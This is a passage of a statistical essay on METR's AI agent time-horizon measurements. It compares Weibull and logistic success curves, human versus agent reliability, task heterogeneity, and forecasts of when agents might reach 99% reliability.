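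The best estimate of an agent's slope usually lies between its own fitted slope and the average across agents. It keeps a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the agent's deviation from that average, where τ² is the variance of the real differences between agents and σ² is the variance due to noise. If half the observed variation were real, the best estimate would move each slope halfway towards the average. METR pulled the slopes towards the average with increasing strength, and predictions kept improving until all agents shared a single slope. On this evidence, the share of real variation is close to zero, and most of the differences in the table above are noise or quirks of the task set. This also helps explain why Hamilton found a flat relation between κ and capability, since κ can't vary much with capability if all the agents have roughly the same shape.

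Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 AI models, using three ways of weighting the tasks and four measures of predictive accuracy. The shared slope predicted more accurately than separate slopes in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was a measure of how well the predicted T50 separates successes from failures, with all tasks weighted equally. They used the same METR data, so their analysis doesn't independently confirm the result, but it does show that the result doesn't depend on METR's choice of score.

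The shared slope also gives a better estimate of the agents' typical shape than any single fit. METR's horizons for Opus 4.6 under this model imply a β of about 0.84, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.7. That is a little above Ord's 0.6 and well inside Hamilton's range. Replacing Opus 4.6's own slope with the shared one shortens its T50 from 12 hours to a little over 8 and lengthens its T80 from about 70 minutes to about 95.

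The slopes could still differ slightly between agents, since 228 tasks are too few to detect small differences, and one unusual agent could go unnoticed among 20. METR ran the test with the logistic curve, so the result applies to κ only to the extent that the logistic and Weibull curves are similar over the range of the data. The test also included only AI models, so it doesn't show whether the difference between their κ of 0.7 and the human baseliners' 0.37 is real.

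## Is the difference between humans and AI agents real?

Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull shape of 0.37 for humans, well below the agents' values. Human results had already looked different in May 2025, when Ord examined METR's chart of them. Humans succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord put the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%, but he got this figure by halving the success rate each time the task length doubled. By his own rule, each doubling should square the success rate, which gives about 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12. The human curve is therefore even further from a constant hazard than he thought.

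Agents now also seem to do better than a constant hazard would predict. With a T50 of 1.5 hours and a Weibull shape parameter of 0.7, an agent would complete 5% of 12-hour tasks. The difference to explain is between this 5% and the human rate of 20% or more.

### How METR made the human curve

METR's baseliners worked in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averaged about five years of experience. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. An attempt succeeded if it reached the task's target score. A wrong guess or an abandoned attempt counted as a failure.

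Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. For the tasks that take longer than a minute, they report 286 successes but give the number of attempts as 558 in one place and about 460 in another, so people succeeded between 51% and 62% of the time. People made about five attempts per task, while each agent made eight.

METR used different rules for two groups of tasks. Its staff made three or four attempts at each of the single-step tasks, which take seconds, and succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. METR had already dropped five such tasks because more than one person failed them. On the machine-learning research problems, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and they could use AI tools. METR then set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

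The resulting human T50 is about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues had expected about eight because they paid for up to eight hours of work. They consider the lower figure artificial and caution against comparing it directly with the agents' horizons.

### The case for error repair

The difference could still reflect how people recover from mistakes and learn as they work. Someone writing a script to convert data files will run it, notice that the dates are wrong, and correct the line responsible. The mistake takes ten minutes to fix but doesn't ruin the task. After several hours on a program, people also know what its output should look like, so they can notice and trace new errors more easily.

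If people repair most of their errors, their remaining failures are mostly failures to understand the task, and those happen early. Hamilton interprets the Weibull shape for humans to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while agents keep failing at random throughout. Ord had also suggested in 2025 that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, which would point to a notable inefficiency in current AI. Hamilton concludes that developers may have to train error recovery separately, since it doesn't seem to come with greater model size.

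No one has observed this pattern directly, though, and the human curve, like the agents' curves, shows it only under the prefix assumption.

### People who gave up

According to Kwa and colleagues, a substantial fraction of the human failures had causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the expertise for the task. Others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The payment scheme added to these failures, because people who doubted they could finish a task could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another.

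Failures like these flatten the success curve if they are about equally common on short and long tasks. Suppose a quarter of all attempts end this way, and the rest face a constant hazard of 10% per hour. People then complete 73% of 15-minute tasks and 34% of eight-hour tasks, and a Weibull curve through those two points has a shape of 0.36. That is almost the same as the human value, although nobody in the example gets better at avoiding or repairing mistakes. If a quarter of real attempts ended this way, these failures would make up half to two-thirds of all failures on tasks longer than a minute, which is high but possible.

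The risk in this example falls because the people who quit do so early, and only the others remain. Hamilton describes this pattern, but METR's payment scheme could produce it even if humans had no talent for fixing errors.

Giving up could also have the opposite effect if people abandon long tasks more often than short ones. The recorded curve would then be too steep, and well-motivated people would have an even lower shape parameter. The eight-hour limit on pay also makes the curve steeper, since it discourages people who would have finished in twelve hours.

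*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post, shows with a calculation how much the baseliners' motivation matters. In METR's logistic fit, people have a T50 of 98 minutes and a success rate of 22% at 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.5's curve had almost the same slope as the human one when METR first published it, so the two crossed only at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, and Opus 4.5 had the higher success rate on any shorter task. If better-motivated people completed half of the 16-hour tasks, the curves would cross at 36 minutes, and people would do better on all longer tasks.

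The near-match in slope was probably due largely to the fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026, since Opus 4.5's curve is steeper in later fits. The human slope in the post corresponds to a Weibull shape of about 0.45, which is closer to the agents' values than Hamilton's 0.37 is.

Agents also give up on tasks. Kwa and colleagues attributed 8 of the 31 failed GPT-4 runs they read to premature abandonment, and 16 of the 32 failed o1 runs. An analysis that did not count quitting as failure for people would have to decide whether to count it as failure for agents.

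### One curve for many people

Each agent has its own curve, but the human curve combines everyone METR hired. As Ord pointed out, a group of people who each have a different constant hazard shows a falling hazard overall, because the people who last longest are mostly those with low hazards.

Pooling agents would have the same effect, but a rough calculation suggests that the effect would be large only if their T50s differed widely. The calculation assumes that every agent has a shape of 0.7. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the T50s of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 range from 1 hour to 5 hours 20 minutes. Their five curves average 85% success at 15 minutes and 21% at eight hours. A Weibull curve through those points has a shape of 0.67, so pooling these agents makes hardly any difference. Adding two versions of GPT-4, each with a T50 of about three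 and a half minutes, lowers the averages to 65% and 15% and the shape to 0.43.

Pooling alone could explain the human shape only if the baseliners differed about as much as GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 do. They could easily differ that much in expertise. A good software engineer with no background in security might fail a cybersecurity task that a specialist finishes in an hour. They differ less in speed, since most single attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

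People also had some choice about what to attempt, whereas agents attempt every task. METR says some human times are missing because nobody chose to try the task. If people took on an eight-hour task mainly when they expected to finish it, the long tasks had better-qualified baseliners than the short ones. This would also flatten the human curve.

### Task lengths that depend on human success

The human curve is also partly circular, because a task's length is the average time taken by the people who completed it. If everyone fails a task, it has no measured length. METR had to estimate the lengths of about 24 of the original 170 tasks because it couldn't get a successful attempt, according to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

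If the human curve leaves out tasks that no human completed, the recorded success rate on each remaining task must be at least 20% when there are five attempts per task, however hard the task is. Among tasks that people complete only 5% of the time, those with at least one success in five attempts would show an average success rate of 22%. The agents' curves have no such minimum, because METR keeps tasks that an agent fails every time.

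This matters most for long tasks, where there are few human results. METR measured human times for only six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.0, and for five of the 31 in TH1.1. The five with human times in TH1.1 may all be machine-learning research problems, because TH1.1 contains exactly five of those. The pass mark for these problems is the average human score, so roughly half of the full eight-hour attempts would pass by design. Under a constant hazard with a T50 of 1.5 hours, the success rate at eight hours would be 2.5%. If the human curve includes these attempts, METR's choice of pass mark raises the curve at long task lengths.

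Other effects of the way METR measures length make the human curve steeper. Able baseliners succeed more often and finish sooner, so tasks that happened to get able baseliners look both shorter and easier for people. This strengthens the link between length and human failure but has no such effect on the agents' results.

METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. On another benchmark, METR corrected for this by dividing human times by the human success rate. It didn't do so for its own tasks, because many of the failures had causes that don't apply to models. The correction would lower the shape of METR's human curve from about 0.45 to 0.33, because it lengthens the hardest tasks most. But the agents' curves use the same task lengths, so their shapes would fall by a similar proportion, and much of the gap between humans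 and agents would remain.

### What a fair comparison would need

Ideally, each person would have their own curve, based on their attempts at many tasks of different lengths. This would be expensive. A single agent makes about 1,360 runs on the TH1.0 tasks, more than all the baseliners' attempts combined. People also remember tasks they have tried, while an agent can start each run afresh, so researchers would need sets of similar tasks instead of exact repeats. They would also have to pay people in a way that didn't reward giving up.

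Pooling the agents would be much cheaper. Researchers could draw about five runs per task from a varied group of agents, drop the tasks that no run completed, and fit a single curve to the rest. If the curve's shape parameter were close to the human value, pooling and task selection would be enough to explain the difference. If it stayed near 0.7, the case for a real human advantage would be stronger, though researchers would still need to consider why the baseliners gave up.

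Ord asked in 2025 for statistical comparisons that could show whether the difference between humans and AI agents is real or an artefact of the experimental setup. Hamilton did not fit people individually or pool the agents, and no one appears to have published either comparison since.

METR's recordings of its baseliners could provide more direct evidence. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Recordings of failed attempts on long tasks could show when each attempt went wrong, and whether people rarely failed late once they had understood the task.

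## Does the Weibull curve fit better than the logistic curve METR uses?

Neither curve clearly fits METR's data better. The Weibull and logistic curves are nearly the same around T50 and diverge on very short and very long tasks, where METR has few useful results. The choice of curve still affects how far away 99% reliability appears to be, and each curve goes with a different explanation of why agents fail.

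### Accumulated risk or too much difficulty

The Weibull curve is a natural match for the idea behind Ord's chain of subtasks, that more work means more chances of a fatal mistake. That idea explains why a long task can be hard even when no single step is hard, and why the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

Unlike the Weibull, METR's curve can't reproduce a constant hazard. Treated as a survival curve, it has the hazard

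h(t) = (β/t) × (t/T50)^β / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

which falls throughout if β is one or less, and otherwise rises at first and then falls. In Zhao's fits to TH1.1, β exceeds one for only one of the ten strongest agents. So METR's own curve has a falling hazard for nearly all of them, and the finding that the fitted risk falls doesn't depend on choosing the Weibull.

The logistic curve corresponds to the idea that an agent fails when a task is too difficult for it. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, describes METR's formula as almost the same as a model from item-response theory, which exam researchers have used since the 1960s. The model gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, and a pupil usually answers correctly when the ability exceeds the difficulty.

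METR's curve follows from this idea. Let a task's difficulty for AI be ln t + ε, where t is its human time and ε is a random deviation, because some tasks are harder or easier for an agent than their length suggests. The agent passes if the difficulty is below its ability, ln T50, so the probability of passing is the probability that ε is less than ln(T50/t). If ε follows a logistic distribution with scale 1/β, this gives exactly METR's formula. In this model, human time is a rough guide to how hard a task is, and an agent can fail without making a mistake during the work, for example because it lacks the key idea for a proof.

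The best evidence for this account is that agents often succeed or fail consistently. On most tasks near its T50, GPT-5 succeeded in every run or failed in every run, which looks more like a mismatch between ability and difficulty than bad luck along the way. A single ability score per agent also summarises METR's results well. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the agents' abilities with an item-response model, and after rescaling, these nearly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). But a model of accumulated risk with one hazard level per agent would probably rank the agents similarly.

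A good fit by either curve doesn't show which account is right, because each curve is compatible with both. The difficulty model produces a Weibull curve if ε follows a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed so that some tasks are much harder than their length suggests but hardly any are much easier.

Ord slightly favours the Weibull as "more plausible ex ante", meaning before looking at the data. Hamilton also found it the more natural explanation of how agents fail, and objected that METR's curve makes failures on easy tasks vanish too quickly. Their preference is reasonable for someone who already thinks of failure as something that happens during the work, but starting with the logistic is just as reasonable for someone who thinks of tasks as exam questions.

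*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) shows how little the shape of a curve can reveal about the cause of failure. It analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems combine mathematics with programming. Holmes and Schmitt measured each problem's length as the average of the five fastest human solves, sorted the problems into six groups by length, and fitted Ord's exponential curve to the success rates. The median R² across 22 systems was 0.92. For GPT-5.4, the exponential gave a half-life of 4.1 hours, close to the T50 of 4.3 hours from METR's logistic curve.

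Yet these problems usually require finding one mathematical idea, and Holmes and Schmitt point out that an agent has little work left to get wrong after that. The exponential curve therefore fitted well on problems where accumulated risk is a doubtful explanation for failure. The test was also fairly lenient, because each system had at most six data points and groups in which it solved nothing were left out. Holmes and Schmitt treat METR's logistic curve, too, as a convenient formula rather than a description of how reasoning breaks down.

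### How the two curves compare on METR's data

Hamilton compared the curves for 14 language models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so only the fit affects the comparison. The Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for the other seven. The logistic did slightly better in his hierarchical model.

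These comparisons scored the curves on the same data used to fit them. Alexander Barry ran a harder test for METR on held-out task families, and the Weibull and the usual logistic had similar errors. The shared-slope logistic did best, so fitting fewer parameters helped more than changing the formula.

METR tried eleven alternatives to its usual curve. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that the agent is expected to fail even a trivial task once in 200 attempts. Another, based on the Cauchy distribution, allows for many more unexpected failures on short tasks and unexpected successes on long ones. Two minimise squared error instead of maximising the likelihood, which reduces the influence of a few unexpected failures on easy tasks. Four use no fixed formula; one of these, for example, takes a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length. For Claude Opus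 4.6, the agent most sensitive to these choices, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in T50 and 2 in T80.

The quality of the human times affects Opus 4.6's T50 far more than the choice between the Weibull and logistic curves. METR's rough correction for errors in those times shortened T50 by more than a third with either curve. After the correction, T50 was 6 hours 49 minutes with the Weibull and 7 hours 38 minutes with the logistic, while T80 was 1 hour 14 minutes with the Weibull and 1 hour 16 minutes with the logistic. On METR's private tasks alone, the two values of T50 were only seven minutes apart.

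### Where the curves part

The curves diverge at high success rates. For tasks much shorter than T50, the failure rates are approximately

- Weibull: 1 − S(t) ≈ ln 2 × (t/T50)^κ
- Logistic: 1 − S(t) ≈ (t/T50)^β

For a fair comparison, the curves should have the same height and the same slope at T50. This requires a logistic slope of β = 2 ln 2 × κ, where κ is the Weibull shape, so a shape of 0.6 pairs with a slope of 0.83. The earlier conversion between κ and β matched the ratio of T80 to T50 instead, and gives slightly different pairs. Halving the length of a short task cuts the failure rate by 34% with the Weibull and by 44% with the logistic, and the difference becomes large over many halvings. The table shows the horizons of an agent with a T50 of 12 hours.

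| Success rate | Weibull (κ = 0.6) | Logistic (β = 0.83) | Logistic horizon ÷ Weibull horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 1 |
| 80% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 2 hours 16 minutes | 1.2 |
| 90% | 31 minutes | 51 minutes | 1.6 |
| 99% | 37 seconds | 2 minutes 52 seconds | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.8 seconds | 11 seconds | 13 |

Beyond 99% reliability, the gap between the two curves roughly triples with each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99% and so on). The curves also diverge on tasks many times longer than T50, where the logistic curve gives a higher chance of success.

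Published estimates of the gap are larger. Ord puts the Weibull's T99 at a twentieth of the logistic's. Hamilton reports that the Weibull horizon is 10 times shorter at one success rate and 100 times shorter at another, but his text prints 99.9% for both, so at least one of the figures must be a misprint. If the curves are matched as in the table, a 20-fold gap at 99% would require a κ of about 0.3, half of Ord's typical value for agents. But curves fitted separately to real results don't have to match at T50, which could explain some of the difference.

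The gap between the two curves can also be smaller. The Weibull and logistic curves that METR fitted to Opus 4.6, before correcting for errors in the human times, have nearly the same T80. Extending them to 99% success gives horizons of about 8 seconds with the Weibull and 19 seconds with the logistic, a ratio of 2.5. The gap depends heavily on the agent and on how the two fits line up, so a factor of 20 shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

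### Are the 99% horizons believable?

The value of the Weibull shape parameter, κ, matters more than the choice between Weibull and logistic. For an agent with a T50 of 12 hours, the Weibull T99 is about 10 minutes with a constant hazard (κ = 1), 37 seconds with a κ of 0.6, and half a second with the human κ of 0.37.

Half a second is hard to believe, because it means that an agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would fail more than 1% of tasks that take a person one second. With the same κ, it would also fail 6% of one-minute tasks, compared with 1.3% at a κ of 0.6 and 0.1% with a constant hazard. Agents do sometimes fail very easy tasks, but these failures may have little to do with task length. People also fail trivial tasks, and METR chose its factor of 0.995 partly because research on human reliability suggests that they do so 0.5% to 1% of the time.

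If failures on easy tasks level off at some minimum rate, neither curve can describe them, because both approach 100% success as tasks get shorter. Such failures make the fitted curve shallower, as happened with Opus 4.6, and push T99 towards zero. An agent with a minimum failure rate of 0.5% would have no T99.9, because its success rate would never exceed 99.5%. A half-second T99 is therefore more likely to result from the formula than from the agent's actual reliability.

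Even the 80% horizons are uncertain. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original paper gave a T80 of 15 minutes. Moss modelled differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and got 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. One of METR's researchers replied below the post that METR's figure is meant to be closer to the value for a random task. Barry suggested that Moss's random-task figure was so low partly because the analysis included tasks whose human times are only expert estimates, which makes difficulty seem to vary more than it does.

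Despite this uncertainty, many people want to know when agents will be reliable enough to work without checking. If all horizons double at the same rate and the shape stays the same, T99 reaches any given length after log₂(T50/T99) doublings. Ord used this method in 2025 and found a delay of about four years, assuming a constant hazard and a doubling time of seven months. Progress has since sped up, and Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months. With a doubling time of four months, the delay is

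- 2 years with a constant hazard
- 2.7 years with METR's logistic at β = 0.83
- 3.4 years with a Weibull κ of 0.6
- 5.5 years with a κ of 0.37.

If agents completed half of all one-day tasks today, they would complete 99% of them in between 2 and 5.5 years. Choosing the Weibull with κ = 0.6 over the matching logistic adds about nine months. Even Ord's factor of 20 would add only 17 months. Lowering the shape parameter κ from 1 to 0.37 adds 3.5 years, so an error in κ can change the forecast much more than choosing the wrong formula.

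The delay also depends on developers improving reliability on short tasks only as a by-product of extending T50. If they found and fixed the causes of careless failures, the success curve would change shape and T99 could catch up much sooner.

### What it would take to tell them apart

Hamilton estimated that telling the Weibull and logistic curves apart by their failure rates on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another. He was considering failure rates of around 0.01%, at which 10,000 attempts would produce about one failure.

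Somewhat longer tasks would be more informative. The agent in the table should fail 1% of tasks just under three minutes long if the logistic is right, and 2.5% if the Weibull is right. A standard power calculation suggests that about 500 independent tasks could distinguish these rates. But this assumes that researchers already know the curve's height and slope at T50. If they don't, they would need large sets of tasks at several lengths, because a logistic with a β of 0.66 also gives a 2.5% failure rate at this length.

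In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite of 228. Those tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults, with far fewer than 1% broken, unfair or wrongly scored. If 2% were impossible to pass, every agent's success rate would level off at 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The two curves differ by only 1.5 percentage points at three minutes, so a few faulty tasks in every hundred could make an agent that follows the logistic curve appear to follow the Weibull curve.

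Longer tasks could also help, since the curves separate again well beyond T50. But METR has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, which is less than three times the T50 it gives for Opus 4.6.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

A spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, may be a better option than either curve. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's regression with a spline that can bend anywhere as long as difficulty never falls as human time increases. All agents share this spline and differ only in ability. METR had tried fitting a separate spline to each agent, but these didn't predict better than the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian think their spline did better because it is shared, so the results of all 26 AI models help determine its shape.

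The fitted spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. To check that the bend wasn't just noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. The spline model did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 accuracy measures, and so did a fuller item-response model with the same kind of spline.

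The improvement comes largely from six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual models, the gain is too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest agents, all three fits nearly coincide, so the spline barely changes the current T50 values.

A flat stretch is still a problem for any curve with a single shape. The Weibull and logistic curves each become a straight line in log human time after the right transformation, and a straight line has the same slope everywhere. Imagine an agent that completes 80% of 2-minute tasks, 77% of 30-minute tasks and 40% of 5-hour tasks. Its Weibull shape parameter, κ, is about 0.06 between 2 and 30 minutes and 0.54 between 30 minutes and 5 hours. A single Weibull curve through the first and last of these success rates has a κ of 0.28, which is too high for the first range and too low for the second.

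The hazard in this example falls and then rises. It averages about 11% per minute over the first 2 minutes, 0.14% over the next 28, and 0.24% from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A Weibull hazard can't change direction, and with a κ of 0.28 it only falls. The hazard of METR's curve can change direction, but only from rising to falling.

METR's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are probably about equally hard for AI, even though the 30-minute tasks take people much longer. This is more likely than agents' risk of failure dropping almost to zero after two minutes of work and rising again after thirty. One possible reason is the time people spend on instructions and submission, which lengthens short tasks without making them much harder for an agent. The pattern fits better with agents failing because a task's difficulty exceeds their ability than with risk accumulating as they work, but it may also be a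 quirk of METR's collection of tasks.

The flat stretch also affects the 99% horizons. For an agent with a T50 of 12 hours, both curves put T99 at less than 3 minutes and T90 at 30 minutes or more, so nearly the whole flat stretch lies between T99 and T90. If agents are about as reliable on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones, a small improvement in ability could raise T99 from 2 minutes to 30. At a four-month doubling time, the calculation above gives about 16 months for that increase. It could take much less, but the next increase, from 30 minutes to several hours, could be much slower.

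## Can the fitted risk fall when no single task gets safer?

Suppose an agent attempts two kinds of task, and the hazard stays constant throughout each task. It is 0.2 per hour of human time for routine file conversions and 2 per hour for finding bugs in undocumented code. The table shows 1,000 runs, 500 of each kind.

| Human time completed | Conversions still going | Bug hunts still going | Average hazard per hour |
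|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1.10 |
| 30 minutes | 452 | 184 | 0.72 |
| 1 hour | 409 | 68 | 0.46 |
| 2 hours | 335 | 9 | 0.25 |

The average hazard falls because the bug hunts fail early and the surviving tasks are mostly conversions. The overall success rate is 90% at six minutes and 34% at two hours. A Weibull curve through those two points has a κ of 0.77, in the middle of Hamilton's range for leading models. To an analyst who saw only the overall rates, this curve would suggest that agents become safer as they work.

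If both kinds of task are equally common at every length, the same arithmetic applies to METR's data, where each task has a single length. The agent completes 67% of two-hour conversions and 2% of two-hour bug hunts, so nearly all its successes at that length are conversions. The fitted curve follows the average of the two rates and has the same falling hazard.

### The frailest fail first

Demographers found the same problem in human mortality. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed life tables for populations whose members differ in their endowment for longevity, which they called frailty. Frail people die sooner, so a larger share of the survivors are hardy at each later age. Standard life tables ignore this, so they underestimate how fast individuals age.

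Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, collected examples of the effect. Released convicts reoffend at a rate that declines with time since release, but this doesn't show that any one person's risk declines, because there may be a reformed group and an unreformed group, each with a constant risk. In the paper's illustration, 80% of the population have a hazard of 0.06 and the rest 0.01. The overall hazard starts at 0.05 and drops to about 0.014 over 75 units of time.

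They also describe a batch of machines in which a few are defective from the start and the others slowly wear out. Engineers who watch the batch for only a short time see its failure rate fall steadily, although no machine's risk ever falls. METR's tasks end at about 30 hours, so its data could miss a later rise in the same way.

The equivalent of frailty for AI agents is *task heterogeneity*, meaning differences in risk between tasks that take humans equally long. Before he wrote about agents, Ord (2023) asked in *The Lindy Effect* why things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer still. He showed that this can happen even if each thing has a constant hazard of unknown size. If the hazard is equally likely to be anything between zero and some maximum, the effective hazard after a long time t is about 1/t. The effect can persist even when each object's own hazard rises as a power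 of time. It fades if every hazard exceeds some fixed minimum, as in the example above, where the average hazard can never fall below 0.2.

Ord applied this result to METR's tasks in a footnote to his 2025 paper on half-lives. The fits that changed his mind in 2026 used aggregate data, so they don't rule out a constant hazard within every task.

The distinction also matters to someone supervising an agent. If a run has lasted two hours without failing and the supervisor doesn't know which kind of task it is, the right estimate of its risk is 0.25 per hour, because surviving that long is evidence that the task is one of the easy ones. A supervisor who knows that the task is a bug hunt should still estimate 2 per hour, because the risk in a bug hunt doesn't fall as the run goes on.

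### Constant hazards that add up to METR's curve

With a smooth spread of hazards, constant risk within each task can reproduce METR's formula exactly. Let the hazard λ vary across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean m, so that low hazards are common and very high ones are rare. An agent completes a task with hazard λ and human time t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over all the tasks of that length gives

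S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/m) e^(−λ/m) e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + mt)

The curve 1/(1 + mt) equals one half when t = 1/m, so T50 is 1/m and the curve can be written as 1/(1 + t/T50). This is METR's log-logistic curve with a slope β of one. Its hazard is 1/(T50 + t), which halves between the start and T50 even though each task's hazard stays constant.

A slope of one also makes T80 a quarter of T50, which is the ratio METR reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model in which each task has its own half-life would therefore match that ratio exactly.

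The tasks' half-lives would have to vary a lot. For an agent with a T50 of one hour, a tenth of tasks would have half-lives above 6.6 hours and another tenth below 18 minutes. On one-hour tasks, the agent's chances of success would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

METR's tasks seem to differ even more. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that made six runs per task would pass every run on about a seventh of the tasks and fail every run on another seventh. METR reported that GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks near its T50 and failed every run on about another third. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on the agent and the task's length.

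### What a fitted shape can rule out

In November 2026, Zhao worked out which within-task shapes are compatible with a given success curve. In Zhao's model, the total hazard of a task up to human time t is

Z × (t/s)^k

Here k is the *within-task shape*, which is the same for all tasks, and Z is the frailty of each task. A task with twice the Z has twice the risk at every point in the task. Z can have any distribution, as long as that distribution is the same for short and long tasks.

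Zhao proved that a Weibull curve with fitted shape κ can come from a within-task shape k if and only if k ≥ κ. A κ of 0.7 is therefore compatible with risk that falls, stays constant or rises steeply within each task. For METR's log-logistic curve, k can be any value of at least β.

This follows from measuring progress through a task by u = (t/s)^k instead of by human time. On this scale, every task has a constant hazard, Z. The overall Weibull curve contains t^κ, which is proportional to u^(κ/k), so the curve is also Weibull in u, with shape κ/k. A mixture of constant hazards can't have a rising overall hazard, because the survivors can only become a safer group. So κ/k is at most one, and k is at least κ.

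The proof must also show that every k above κ is possible. Zhao relies on a 1986 result by Philip Hougaard, who found a distribution of Z that produces an exact Weibull curve for any ratio κ/k below one. A different distribution, published in 1990, does the same for the log-logistic curve. When k equals β, this second distribution reduces to the exponential distribution in the previous example.

The possibilities differ in how much the tasks have to vary. A risky task behaves like a longer one, so we can express its risk as an effective length. With Hougaard's distribution, the standard deviation of the logarithm of effective length, among tasks that take humans equally long, is

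1.28 × √(1/κ² − 1/k²)

The table applies this to a κ of 0.7, roughly the value that METR's shared slope implies for AI agents. The last column expresses one standard deviation as a factor.

| Within-task shape k | Risk within each task | Typical variation in effective length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | falls | none |
| 0.8 | falls slowly | factor of 2.4 |
| 1 | constant | factor of 3.7 |
| 1.5 | rises | factor of 5.1 |
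| 2 | rises quickly | factor of 5.6 |

All five rows produce the same success curve, so comparing how well they fit cannot separate them. If each agent runs each task only once, adding more tasks would only make the estimate of κ more precise. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard, with the hazard varying between tasks, and a Weibull fit to single runs gave a κ of 0.53. That is lower than most of the values that people have taken as evidence of falling risk.

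κ equals k only when all tasks of the same length are equally risky, which is plainly untrue of METR's tasks. Any variation between them pushes κ below k, so a κ somewhat below one is what we should expect even if the risk within each task is constant. Zhao's result doesn't show that the risk is constant or rising, though. It removes the fitted shape as an argument for falling risk.

The limit on k depends on two assumptions. One is that short and long tasks have the same mix of frailties. If long tasks tend to be riskier per hour than short ones, the overall curve drops faster than it would from the risk within tasks alone, and k can lie below κ. METR doesn't count work that splits trivially into small pieces as a long task, so its long tasks may well be riskier per hour.

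The other assumption is that the fitted formula is exactly right. In Zhao's fits to TH1.0, the log-logistic slope β is 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5. If the log-logistic formula is exactly right, these slopes rule out constant or falling risk within tasks for both agents. But the Weibull curves that approximately match these fits have shapes of 0.87 and 0.91, which allow rising, constant or falling risk. The data aren't enough to distinguish the two formulas, and Zhao gives no confidence intervals for β, so these slopes are weak evidence of rising risk.

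Zhao's paper discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. But the proofs of these results are short and rely on published theorems.

### Failures that have nothing to do with length

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the amount of work. The agent may misread the instructions, submit its answer in the wrong format or hit a broken tool at the start. If a share q of runs fail this way at every length and the rest face a constant hazard, the success curve is

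S(t) = (1 − q) × e^(−λt)

If the constant hazard alone gives an agent a half-life of one hour, and 5% of runs fail regardless of length, the agent completes 94% of 36-second tasks and 47.5% of one-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through these two points has a κ of 0.55. With a flat failure rate of 0.5%, which METR used in one of its alternative curves, κ is 0.88. A rate of about 2% gives a κ of 0.7.

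The risk in this example falls only once, after a few runs fail at the very beginning, and is constant from then on. That drop gives no reason to expect the tenth hour of a task to be safer than the second.

Flat failures affect the shape mainly through short tasks. Between six minutes and one hour, the same 5% rate gives a κ of 0.79, because ordinary failures soon outnumber the flat ones as tasks get longer. The effect therefore grows with the agent's ability. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours should almost never fail a 36-second task. If it still fails 5% of all tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, its κ between 36 seconds and 12 hours is 0.38.

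So κ can fall from one generation of agents to the next without any change in how risk develops during a task. This may be partly why the newest agents in Zhao's fits have the lowest κ. METR's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 supports this explanation, since κ rose sharply when METR counted the model's failures on short tasks as successes. But newer agents may also make fewer careless mistakes, which would raise κ.

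### Errors in the human times

Even if all tasks carried the same risk per hour, errors in their recorded lengths would make their risks look different. Some tasks recorded as one hour really take three hours, and some take 20 minutes. The agent fails the longer tasks more often and the shorter ones less often, and averaging over them gives a flatter curve.

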